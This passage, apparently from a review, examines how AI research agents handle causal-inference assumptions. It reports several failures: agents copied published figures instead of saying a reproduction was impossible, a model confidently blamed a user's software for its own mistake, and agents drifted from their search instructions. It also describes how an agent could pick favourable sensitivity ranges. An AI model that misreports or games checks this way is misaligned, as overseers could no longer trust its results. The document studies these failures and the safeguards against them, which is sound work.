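Mendelian randomisation, a kind of medical study that suits automation, uses genetic variants as instruments. To test whether higher body weight raises blood pressure, for instance, researchers use variants that make people slightly heavier. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so independence is more plausible here than for living near a college. Independence can still fail if people of different ancestry differ both in their genes and in their diet or living conditions.

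Exclusion is usually harder to defend because many variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. A variant that affects blood pressure by making people heavier satisfies exclusion only if it has no other route to blood pressure, such as altering how the kidneys handle salt.

As in the college example, a direct effect biases the ratio estimate by γ/π, where π is now the variant's effect on weight. Studies often combine dozens of variants or more, which allows checks that are impossible with a single instrument. One common check, MR-Egger regression, fits a line to the variants' associations with the outcome plotted against their associations with weight. If the direct effects are unrelated to the variants' effects on weight, the intercept estimates the average direct effect and the slope estimates β.

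An invented example with a true effect of 0.10 shows when this works. In the first case, every variant has a direct effect of 0.01. In the second, each variant's direct effect is 0.05 times its strength.

| | Effect on treatment, π | Association with outcome, γ = 0.01 | Association with outcome, γ = 0.05π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Variant B | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Variant C | 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
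| Intercept of the line | | 0.01 | 0 |
| Slope of the line | | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When the variants' direct effects on blood pressure are equal, the intercept is nonzero, which reveals the problem, and the slope recovers the true effect. But if the direct effects are proportional to the variants' effects on weight, the intercept is zero and the slope is wrong. The three ratio estimates also all equal 0.15, so a test for disagreement among the variants misses the problem too. Direct effects would be proportional in this way if all the variants acted on a hormone that separately raises both weight and blood pressure.

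MRAgent, one of the systems that Sawarni and colleagues list, automates this kind of study. It searches the medical literature for diseases and their possible causes, then runs the analysis on each pair using public data from genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the genome for links to a trait. Standard software computes the MR-Egger intercept, tests whether the variants give different estimates, and repeats the analysis leaving out each variant in turn, so an agent can run these checks without knowing what any of the genes do. Yet biological knowledge is often the best evidence about exclusion. A variant in the gene that encodes a protein is usually a more credible instrument for the level of that protein than a variant elsewhere whose function is unknown.

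Researchers complained about formulaic papers of this type before such agents were common. In 2024 Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith, a founder of Mendelian randomisation, described a deluge of papers that used the method and reported misleading findings. In 2025 Suchak and colleagues documented a similar surge in papers that use an American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

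These counts are good evidence that the studies were mass-produced, but only grounds to suspect that AI was involved. Suchak and colleagues linked the surge to AI-assisted writing and to paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of manufactured articles. However, free software and public data had already made such studies quick to produce, and changing the names of the trait and disease in a template would produce much the same text. Showing that an agent chose the instruments in a particular paper would require the authors' disclosure or a log of the work.

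### How many researchers use agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Although 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent such as Claude Code more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% among public health researchers.

These figures may be too high for the profession as a whole. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited people for a study that offered access to its paid accounts, so the survey probably attracted researchers who were already interested. But the survey counted only command-line tools, and use has probably grown since March.

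Agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, or about half a paper more each. Anthropic found no sign that they submitted more papers to journals. It cautions that early adopters may already have been more productive, and it has not yet assessed the quality of their work.

Most agent users probably still choose their own research designs. Nearly all (97%) used AI to write analysis code, and many AI users also asked for advice on methods, but the published results don't show how often that advice determined an identification assumption. Agent use was highest among doctoral students and postdocs, at just over a quarter, and less than half that among tenured professors, so the people most likely to use agents tend to have the least experience judging research designs. Cunningham describes a session in which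 Claude confidently blamed his software for a strange result. Claude had actually compared groups at a single point in time and never computed the difference-in-differences he wanted. He caught the error because he knew two of the estimates should have matched.

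## Sensitivity analysis: how wrong the assumption can be before the conclusion changes

An instrument can be informative even if its direct effect on the outcome is not exactly zero. Sensitivity analysis relaxes the exclusion assumption by a stated amount and recalculates the result, so researchers can see how large a violation would change the conclusion. In the college example, few people would defend the literal claim that living near a college affects pay only through schooling, so the debate becomes whether any other effect could be as large as 1% of earnings. An overseer can dispute that number, but an agent can also choose it to suit its result.

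### A range or a prior for the direct effect

In *Plausibly Exogenous*, Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012) replaced the assumption that γ = 0 with either a range of possible values for γ or a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely the analyst considers each value. They applied the idea to retirement savings accounts, the demand for margarine and the return to schooling.

With a range, the analyst tries each value of γ, subtracts it from the reduced form and divides by the first stage:

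β = (reduced form − γ) / π.

Suppose a sample of 40,000 people gives a reduced form of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005, and treat the first stage of 0.2 as known. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, so a 95% interval extends 0.049 on either side.

| Assumed direct effect, γ | Estimated return to schooling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.101 to 0.199 |
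| 0 | 0.10 | 0.051 to 0.149 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.099 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.049 to 0.049 |

An analyst who assumes only that γ lies between −0.01 and 0.01 reports the union of all the intervals in that range, which runs from about 0.001 to 0.199. The result is still barely significant. It stops being significant once γ exceeds about 0.010, and the estimate reaches zero at 0.02. These are breakdown points, the smallest violations that overturn a particular conclusion. A larger sample would narrow each interval, but the union would always include everything from 0.05 to 0.15.

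A prior usually gives a narrower interval because it gives extreme values little weight. A normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.005 puts about 95% of its weight between −0.01 and 0.01. Adding its variance to that of the reduced form gives an interval from 0.031 to 0.169. If the analyst thinks college towns probably pay better and moves the mean to 0.01, the interval becomes −0.019 to 0.119, which includes zero, so the change in the prior alone makes the result insignificant.

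Later work extends the method. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) builds a limit on direct effects into the Anderson-Rubin test. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) adapts the method to yes-or-no outcomes, where γ is measured on a scale that the probit model converts into probabilities. If one unit on that scale changes the probability by 30 percentage points on average, a γ of 0.1 changes it by about 3 points. An overseer should ask for the effect in percentage points, because few people can judge whether 0.1 on the probit scale is plausible.

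### Comparing hidden confounders with recorded ones

A single γ is easiest to judge when the instrument has one direct effect. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, point out that it becomes a complicated mixture when an instrument has several direct effects and confounders. They describe the omitted variables by how much they explain instead. Let R²z be the share of the variation in the instrument that the omitted variables explain, after accounting for the recorded covariates. Let R²y be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that they explain, after accounting for the instrument as well. The largest bias they can cause in the reduced form is

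√(R²y × R²z / (1 − R²z)) × (spread of the outcome / spread of the instrument),

where each spread is the standard deviation left after the same adjustments. In the college example, the spread of log earnings is about 0.506 and that of location is 0.5. Omitted variables that explain 1% of each could therefore shift the reduced form by about 0.0102, just enough to make the result insignificant.

Cinelli and Hazlett call this 1% the robustness value, the minimum share of both the instrument and the outcome that omitted variables must explain to change the conclusion. They also define an extreme robustness value, the minimum share of the instrument that omitted variables must explain when their share of the outcome is unlimited.

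In the data from Card's college-proximity study, the instrumental estimate of 0.132 has a robustness value of 0.67% and an extreme robustness value of 0.05%. The 95% interval for the reduced form starts at 0.007, so a direct effect (γ) of about 0.7% of wages would be enough to make the result insignificant.

Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether hidden confounders could be that strong by comparing them with covariates the survey recorded. Living in a metropolitan area explains about 0.6% of the remaining variation in proximity and 2% of that in earnings. With a confounder of that strength, the estimate would need a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.55 to remain statistically significant, but its t-statistic is 2.33. Allowing for such a confounder widens the interval for the return to schooling to between −0.02 and 0.40. A confounder as strong as race gives much the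 same interval. Parental income or finer geographic differences could easily be that important, so Cinelli and Hazlett conclude that the study's evidence is questionable.

Large samples do not protect against this problem. To withstand omitted variables that explain 1% of both the instrument and the outcome, a result needs a t-statistic of 2.28 with about 1,000 observations and 12 with a million. An agent that analyses tax records could report a t-statistic of 8 that is due entirely to a small confounder.

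Cinelli and Hazlett decline to propose a universal threshold. Ruling out confounders that explain 1% of the variation in the instrument would be hard in an observational study like Card's, whereas 1% may be a lot for a genetic variant's effect on a complex trait. They stress that the method shows how much confounding would change a conclusion, not how much exists. Researchers rarely do this kind of analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett report that only one of 27 papers that used instruments in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 included a formal sensitivity analysis for unobserved variables, and that none of 34 papers in two leading sociology journals between 2004 and 2022 did.

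### When instruments disagree

With several instruments, the data can sometimes show that at least one assumption is false. For this case, Masten and Poirier (2021), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, propose finding the smallest direct effects that would make the instruments consistent with one another, then reporting every value of β that such effects allow. They call these values the falsification adaptive set. The researcher doesn't have to choose γ because the disagreement between the instruments determines how far to relax exclusion.

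The calculation is simple if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The analyst estimates the effect using each instrument in turn, with the others as control variables, because an instrument with a direct effect on the outcome would otherwise be an omitted variable. The set runs from the smallest estimate to the largest.

Masten and Poirier applied this to a study of whether highways increase exports from 66 American regions. The study used three instruments: railways in 1898, historical exploration routes and a 1947 highway plan. The original estimate from all three was 0.39. When each instrument was used alone, with the other two as controls, the highway plan gave 0.18 and the exploration routes gave 0.42. Railways were then too weak an instrument to use, so the set was 0.18 to 0.42. With all the study's additional controls, the set widened to between 0.18 and 0.69.

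The set is entirely positive, but it covers only violations just large enough to explain the disagreement. Masten and Poirier also tried a method that requires the analyst to choose the direct effects. When they assumed that each instrument directly raised the outcome by about 0.12 per standard deviation, the corrected estimate fell from 0.39 to −0.30. How robust a study looks can therefore depend on which violations the analyst considers.

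Instruments that share a bias cause a more serious problem. In the earlier example, two invalid instruments both gave 0.15, although the true return is 0.10. Because the estimates agree, the falsification adaptive set is the single value 0.15, provided each estimate already holds the other instrument fixed. An agent could also shrink the set by proposing variations on one idea or by dropping an instrument whose estimate differs from the others. With only one instrument, the method returns the usual estimate.

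### Violations of parallel trends

Rambachan and Roth developed a similar method for difference-in-differences. It limits how far the two groups' trends could have diverged after the policy, based on how far they diverged before it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes their "relative magnitudes" version, in which a parameter M̄ sets the limit. If M̄ = 1, the violation of parallel trends after the policy can be no larger than the largest one before it.

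In the invented minimum wage example, the estimated effect on teenage employment was −2 percentage points. Suppose the gap between the two groups of states had changed by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 points in the three years before the increase. For the first year after the increase, ignoring sampling error, M̄ = 1 allows a bias of up to 0.8 points in either direction, so the effect lies between −2.8 and −1.2 points. The breakdown point is 2/0.8 = 2.5, because a violation 2.5 times as large as the largest earlier one could account for the whole estimate.

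*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes that a researcher might prefer to use the average earlier violation as the benchmark instead of the largest. The average here is 0.5, which raises the breakdown point to 4 without changing the strength of the evidence. A reader who sees only "robust up to 4" could easily mistake it for a stronger result.

In another version, Rambachan and Roth limit how sharply an existing difference in trends can change. M = 0 then means that the earlier difference in trends continues in a straight line (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). If teenage employment in the states that raised their minimum wage had been falling by a steady 0.5 points a year relative to the others, the estimated effect would be −1.5 rather than −2. With relative magnitudes, M̄ = 0 means exact parallel trends, so an agent that reports a value of M needs to state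 which restriction it used.

Researchers report the interval at several values. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), for example, uses 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and treats the result as not robust at any value where the interval includes zero. These intervals tend to be wider when the earlier trends are uncertain, which is an improvement on the usual test for differences in earlier trends. A small, noisy study can pass that test because it cannot detect the differences.

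The method still assumes that the past is a useful guide, so it offers little protection against differences that begin when the law takes effect. Employers might also cut jobs before the increase, which would distort the earlier trends. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) allows for both problems together, but the analyst must choose more parameters.

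| Method | What the analyst supplies | What it produces | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and colleagues | A range or prior for γ | An interval for the effect | Whether the range or prior is realistic |
| Cinelli and Hazlett | A strength for the omitted variables, often based on a recorded covariate | Robustness values and an adjusted interval | Whether hidden confounders could be that strong |
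| Masten and Poirier | Several instruments and a cutoff for weak ones | A range of estimates | Whether the violations are larger than the disagreement suggests |
| Rambachan and Roth | A limit on how far trends can diverge | An interval for the effect | Whether earlier trends are a good guide to later ones |

### Who chooses the range

An agent can protect its result by choosing favourable inputs, even if it does every calculation correctly. In the college example, the result remains significant if γ can be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, but not if it can reach 0.012, a difference of only 0.2% of earnings.

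An agent has similar freedom in choosing the benchmark. Card's result fails against a confounder as strong as living in a metropolitan area. If the agent instead chose a covariate that explained 0.1% of the variation in both proximity and earnings, the required t-statistic would be only about 2.02, and the result would pass. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that the relative importance of recorded and hidden variables can be defined in many ways, each of which leads to a different robustness check. An agent could run them all and report the most favourable one. The experiments on specification search did not test whether agents do this, but the opportunity is similar.

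One remedy is to set the range before anyone sees the estimates, so the agent doesn't know whether 0.01 or 0.012 is the value that would change the conclusion. The commitment has to cover the method, units and benchmark covariate as well as the range. It works less well for familiar data, because a model may have memorized the published estimates. Committing early also doesn't make a carelessly chosen range realistic, and an agent biased toward significant results could commit to a very narrow range every time.

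Having someone else set the range removes that incentive, provided they do not know the result. That person may also know the subject better. A labour economist, for example, could look up how much more comparable workers earn in college towns and use that figure to judge how large γ might be. This takes time, and an overseer who has to do it for 100 candidate instruments will probably use one standard range for all of them, which would be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

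An agent that reports only the breakdown point doesn't have to choose a range. It would write that the result loses significance if living near a college raises pay by more than 1.0% through other routes, and the reader would decide whether that is plausible. I expect this to be the hardest report to manipulate, though the agent can still choose whether to report the breakdown point for significance (0.010) or for the estimate (0.02).

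However, the breakdown point is not useful for ranking instruments. The γ that reduces the estimate to zero equals the reduced form, which includes any direct effect of the instrument. Suppose schooling has no effect and an invalid instrument directly raises earnings by 4%. Its breakdown point is 0.04, twice that of the college example, so its bias makes it look more robust. An agent that screened many instruments by breakdown point would tend to keep invalid ones.

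These remedies work best together. The agent can report the breakdown point, while someone who has not seen that number writes down the largest direct effect they consider plausible. A later section covers who should keep the record of these estimates.

Some researchers try to estimate γ from a group whose treatment the instrument cannot change. *Moving Away from the Joneses to Move Ahead* (2021), a study of migration, estimates γ from people who did not migrate instead of using "arbitrary prior values". But selecting people by whether they migrated conditions on the treatment, which can create a false association between the instrument and the outcome. A group defined by something settled before the treatment would be safer, though the instrument's direct effect in that group might still differ from its direct effect in everyone else.

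### How well language models judge magnitudes

An overseer might ask a second language model for the range. None of the studies described here asked a model to bound a direct effect, but several tested similar judgements.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort did not consistently improve the results. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may be less overconfident.

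Overconfidence this large would change conclusions. If errors are roughly normal, an interval that contains the truth 44% of the time has to be about 3.4 times as wide to contain it 95% of the time. In the college example, a model's range of ±0.004 would become about ±0.013, and the result would no longer be significant.

Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the problem with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to decide how much to widen the intervals. Doing the same for γ would require known direct effects. Experiments that randomise both the instrument and the treatment could supply some, but those effects might not resemble the ones in observational studies.

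Asking several models may not help much either. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Gemini model to predict regression coefficients. The models' errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two models. Averaging 20 answers from the Gemini model was no more accurate than using one. Most of the detailed tests used only the Gemini model, so the correlation between the errors of today's best models remains unknown.

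Much of the shared error came from reporting each variable's overall association with the outcome instead of its effect with the other variables held fixed. A model that made this mistake when asked how much college towns raise pay might give the whole earnings gap between those towns and others, part of which comes from schooling. Its estimate of γ would then be too large, and a valid instrument could look unreliable.

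Models seem better at judging the direction of a relationship than its size. On three problems that Zou and Liu built from known formulas, the Gemini model got the sign of every relevant coefficient right but misjudged the magnitudes. On six real datasets, it got 50 to 88% of the signs right. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) also found that models could suggest the correct direction of associations, but their more informative priors were often too confident.

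*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tested language models on E-values, which measure how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The models interpreted the values sensibly and suggested plausible confounders. An overseer can investigate these confounders, but a list of them doesn't show how strongly each is related to treatment and outcome.

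Knowing the direction of a direct effect does not always make the conclusion more secure. If everyone agreed that living near a college could not directly lower pay, the range for γ in the college example would shrink from [−0.01, 0.01] to [0, 0.01]. The top of the interval for the return to schooling would fall from 0.199 to 0.149, but the bottom would stay at 0.001. Whether the data show that schooling raises pay would still depend on the size of the direct effect.

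## Trials of auditing: can people or models catch a bad assumption?

An overseer who cannot judge every assumption can ask another person or a model to audit the study and report where it looks weak. Researchers have tried this with planted flaws, published papers and real coding errors. Auditors often catch problems that are visible in a study's text or code, but a false exclusion assumption may not be visible in either.

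### Planted flaws

ARGUS is a language-model system that audits difference-in-differences studies. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built it around eleven dimensions of a study:

- **The comparison:** parallel trends, no reaction before the policy starts, no spillovers between places, a suitable comparison group, and no other policy starting at the same time
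- **The analysis:** staggered start dates, specification, statistical inference, and the choice of sample period
- **The supporting material:** placebo and robustness checks, and consistent measurement of the data

For each dimension, ARGUS has a written statement of what must be true, what an analyst should observe if it is, and what evidence a credible paper would report. ARGUS searches the paper for a fixed list of terms, and a model then judges whether the matching passages concern that dimension. If any do, the model rates the risk as low, medium or high. If none do, ARGUS abstains.

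Nobody knows the true effect of a real policy, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a short fictional study with adequate evidence on every dimension and planted one flaw at a time. They made some flaws by deleting a section, such as the placebo tests, and others by rewriting a section to describe a poor design. In an early version, the planted sentences contained the phrases the detector searched for, so its score of 100% was meaningless. Zhang and colleagues then reworded the flaws to avoid those phrases and added a larger set of 33.

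| Method | Detected, of 11 flaws | Detected, of 33 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2 (18%) | 8 (24%) |
| GPT-4o, one prompt for the whole study | 9 (82%) | 24 (73%) |
| GPT-4o, one prompt per dimension | 11 (100%) | 29 (88%) |
| GPT-4o in ARGUS | 8 (73%) | 24 or 25 (75%) |

Reading for meaning clearly works better than searching for keywords, which missed every rewritten section in the smaller set. The extra components in ARGUS did not improve detection over simpler prompts, although the differences among the three GPT-4o methods are small enough to be due to chance. In all three cases that ARGUS missed in the smaller set, the section had been deleted, and ARGUS abstained because it found nothing to assess.

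A model can also reach a high detection rate by flagging almost everything. When Zhang and colleagues ran the larger test with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o, Claude caught 30 of the 33 flaws. But it also flagged nine of the eleven dimensions in the sound version of the study, whereas GPT-4o flagged one.

### Published papers

Zhang and colleagues then ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers. It abstained on about 40% of the assessments and rated about 44% as high risk. To check whether the ratings were reasonable, two people from outside the team independently labelled five of the papers and then resolved their disagreements.

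This gave 55 assessments to compare. ARGUS abstained on 22 of them, although both people had found relevant evidence for 19 of those. On the other 33, its rating was harsher than the human label 25 times and never more lenient. It rated 24 as high risk, while the people gave that label to only two of the 55.

Most of the excess came from failed searches. A full paper usually contains some passage with the right vocabulary, so ARGUS passed a loosely related section to the model, which marked the evidence as missing and rated the risk as high. Lowering those ratings to medium raised exact agreement with the human labels from 8 of 33 to 25 of 33. But answering "medium" every time would have matched 26, so the higher agreement doesn't show that ARGUS can tell strong evidence from weak.

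False alarms take up expert time. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an automated check of 20 published studies that used American cancer registry data. The check flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings. Experts examined ten of these and judged that nine had no consequential problem and one needed further investigation. Reviewing the flags may still be a good use of their time if the alternative is to read all 579 findings, but an overseer should investigate a flagged finding before concluding that it is wrong.

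ARGUS audits the evidence a paper reports, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so even a perfectly calibrated version would not test whether an identification assumption is true. It would give a sound comparison a poor rating if the reporting were careless, and it could give a study with a false assumption a good rating if the paper included the full set of conventional figures, which agents are already good at producing. Suppose a state cut payroll taxes in the month it raised its minimum wage, and the paper never mentions the tax cut. An auditor that reads only the paper can note that it doesn't discuss other policies, but cannot discover the tax cut. The ARGUS code includes a tool for looking up policies, which might have helped here, but the experiments never used it.

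Hullman (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. She accepts that automated checks can extend what human reviewers do. A valid study needs results that reproduce and citations that exist, but these are not enough to make it valid. She argues that reviewers should not use such signals, or others like preregistration and robustness, to filter good science from bad, because the theory behind them is incomplete or contested.

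### An auditor who has seen the answer

Knowing the expected result can also compromise an audit. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 published papers. An agent receives a study's data and code and has to reproduce particular results. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%.

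Ten of the tasks are impossible because data or code are missing, and the correct answer is to say so. Alizadeh and colleagues ran these tasks three times under each of three conditions. In one, the agents also received the published paper. In another, they received the paper and were told to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

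| What the agent received | Claude Code: correctly reported as impossible | Codex: correctly reported as impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, plus the instruction to match the paper | 70% | 60% |

When the agents got these tasks wrong, they tended to copy numbers from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not be run. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the instruction. That seems right for Codex, but Claude Code scored slightly lower with the paper but without the instruction, so just seeing the published answer can explain its errors. Each percentage comes from only 30 answers, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

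An overseer who looked only at an auditor's overall score across all 221 tasks would miss this problem. With the instruction, Claude Code's score barely changed, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, mainly because Codex gave up less often.

A simple precaution is to hide the estimated effect from whoever audits the assumption. In the college example, the auditor needs to know the first stage, since the bias is γ/π, but does not need to know whether schooling was estimated to raise earnings.

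### People working with a model

A model might be more useful as an assistant to a human auditor. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 288 researchers divided into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published study's results, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the article or the code themselves.

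| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This may be because the teams with ChatGPT spent time on its suggestions that they would otherwise have spent reading the code. The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the size of the gap probably doesn't apply to current models. But it does show that people working with a model can miss errors they would have caught alone.

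Coding errors are also easier to audit than identification assumptions, because someone who suspects an error can confirm it by checking the code. None of the trials described here asked economists to judge a model's written defence of an instrument that the experimenters knew to be valid or invalid. The reviewers in the immigration experiment came closest. They did not judge causal assumptions, and still agreed only modestly about whether an analysis was acceptable. The test suggested earlier for models, an invented town with a hidden direct effect, would also work for people.

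### How much a critic improves the odds

A critic's value depends on how many bad proposals it rejects, how many good ones it passes, and how many were good to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes 100 instruments, 20 of them valid, and a critic passes 90% of the valid ones and rejects 64% of the invalid ones. The 64% matches IV Co-Scientist, whose critics rejected 16 of 25 discredited instruments on the more likely reading of its results. Nobody has measured what share of an agent's proposals are valid or how often a critic passes the valid ones.

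| Stage | Valid | Invalid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After one critic | 18 | 28.8 | 38% |
| After a second critic with independent errors | 16.2 | 10.4 | 61% |
| After a second critic with identical errors | 18 | 28.8 | 38% |

One critic nearly doubles the share of valid instruments, but most of the instruments it passes are still invalid. A second critic helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If half of the invalid instruments that pass the first critic have a flaw that neither critic can detect, the second critic raises the valid share to 45% instead of 61%.

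A valid instrument is 0.90/0.36 = 2.5 times as likely to pass a critic as an invalid one, so each independent critic that passes an instrument multiplies its odds of being valid by 2.5. If only 5 of the 100 proposals were valid, the valid share among those that passed one critic would be 12%, and if 50 were valid, it would be 71%. Under the other reading of the IV Co-Scientist results, critics reject only 36% of bad instruments, and one critic would raise the original 20% to only 26%.

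Letting the agent revise rejected proposals can undo most of the gain. Suppose the agent may reword each rejected proposal twice, and the critic judges every version independently. An invalid instrument then has a 74% chance of passing (1 − 0.64³), and only 25% of the instruments that pass are valid. This calculation doesn't apply to revisions that remove a flaw, but an overseer reading the final list cannot easily tell those from rewordings.

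Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model once made the same mistake in a regression discontinuity analysis, and the models that Zou and Liu tested made highly correlated errors about magnitudes. In the ARGUS tests, three other models gave the same risk rating as GPT-4o on 19 to 26 of the 33 flawed studies. Some of the disagreements arose because one model gave harsher ratings overall, so they are not necessarily evidence of independent errors. A critic with different information, such as local wage data or years of work in the region, seems more likely than another model reading the same text to catch what the first critic missed.

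### A log of everything the agent tried

An overseer who sees only the surviving proposal cannot tell how many others the agent discarded. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a way to record the whole search using four files:

- a written statement of the task and its rules
- one script that the agent may edit
- an evaluator that the agent may not edit, which runs the script on fixed data and returns a score
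- a log of every attempt, including the failures

After the search ends, the researcher scores the winning script once on data that the agent never had.

Shin used this to search for better ways of combining 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. Three searches made 661 attempts. The table shows the winning methods' errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

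| | Error on the search data | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three looked like improvements during the search, but one did worse than the simple average on later data. The agents also drifted from their instructions, according to the logs. They were told to tune a particular method without combining it with others, although the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Search 2 ended up with a different method, based on ranking the forecasters.

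No later data will reveal an instrument's direct effect on the outcome, whereas growth figures eventually arrive and can expose a bad forecast. The evaluator also has no obvious score to use, since a high F statistic and agreement with other instruments can both favour invalid instruments. Shin notes that the procedure constrains the search but does not replace formal statistical correction for it.

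The log is still worth having because a strong first stage doesn't rule out harmful selection. *Humans in the Loop* (Stevenson and Fischman, 2026) finds that, under plausible assumptions about how researchers select results, instrumental estimates can be highly biased even with a first-stage F of 200, well above the 104.7 that Lee and colleagues require. A short list of suspicious choices would not be enough either. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex were both instructed to favour a hypothesis, and the two agents' resulting changes were essentially uncorrelated across 193 analytical decisions.

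For instruments, the most useful part of the log may be the agent's reasons for rejecting candidates. If an agent rejects library size because well-funded colleges may also teach better, but keeps campus facilities, the overseer can apply the same objection to campus facilities.

The log should also include the researcher's messages. The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without reference to the data and did not revise it after seeing results. If the researcher reads a disappointing estimate and asks for another instrument, rerunning the agent will not reproduce that decision.

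### How many robustness checks are enough

Journals usually ask for some robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with small changes. Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* shows why a fixed number of checks becomes less informative as they get easier to run. Suppose a journal requires five favourable checks, and each check has a 5% chance of favouring a false hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, an author who can run 20 independent checks has a 0.3% chance of finding at least five favourable ones. With 200 checks the chance rises to 97%, though the published table looks the same in both cases.

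According to a summary by dyb, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by Sekeres and Nic Fishman, estimates how many checks journals would now have to require. It compares a 14-minute automated reproduction with the fastest human reanalysis in a set of published replications, which took 40 hours. This makes testing about 172 times faster. In their model, a journal that used to rely on 50 checks would need about 7,000 to keep false discoveries at 5% of accepted findings. The figure rests on one timing comparison and a stylised model, and they use it to show that counting checks no longer works, not to recommend a target. They also find that wider disclosure is a better remedy than a stricter significance threshold.

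They recommend that researchers list every reasonable analysis before seeing any results, have a second agent review the list, and then run every analysis on it. Sekeres considers an alternative that requires fewer analyses, in which the editor picks checks at random from the list. Suppose 20% of hypotheses are true, and a check favours a true hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A favourable result from one randomly chosen check raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 20% to 80%. A favourable result from a check that the author picked after a long search may barely change that probability.

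Neither remedy works if every check relies on the same false assumption. In the college example with 40,000 people, the reduced form would be significant about 98% of the time if schooling raised earnings by 10% a year. It would be significant just as often if schooling had no effect and location directly raised earnings by 2%. A favourable check is equally likely either way, so even 7,000 of them could not help the editor choose between the explanations. Sekeres recognises the related limit that authors can move their search to the choice of hypothesis or to the list of reasonable analyses.

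### Fixing assumptions before seeing outcomes

Committing to an assumption early prevents an agent from choosing the one that gives a convenient answer, as the agents with opposing beliefs did in the immigration experiment. Restricting an agent's access enforces this more reliably than asking it to commit. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents re-analysed 324 papers. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed the data could not regress any outcome on the treatment, and another agent finalized all the alternative analyses before any agent estimated them. Scripts checked the files after each step, and no agent checked its own work.

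The same project barred agents from reading published critiques or replications of the paper they were analysing, which stopped them from copying a known verdict. That makes sense in a study of robustness. But an agent auditing the exclusion restriction should see the critiques, since other researchers' findings are often the best evidence available, though it should not see the estimates.

Telling a model precisely what to estimate also helps. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) studied how framing affects whether a model controls for variables measured after an exposure. Controlling for these variables can remove part of the effect under study. Framing influenced the model, GLM-5.2, less when the researchers told it that they wanted the total causal effect, or otherwise signalled the right choice more clearly.

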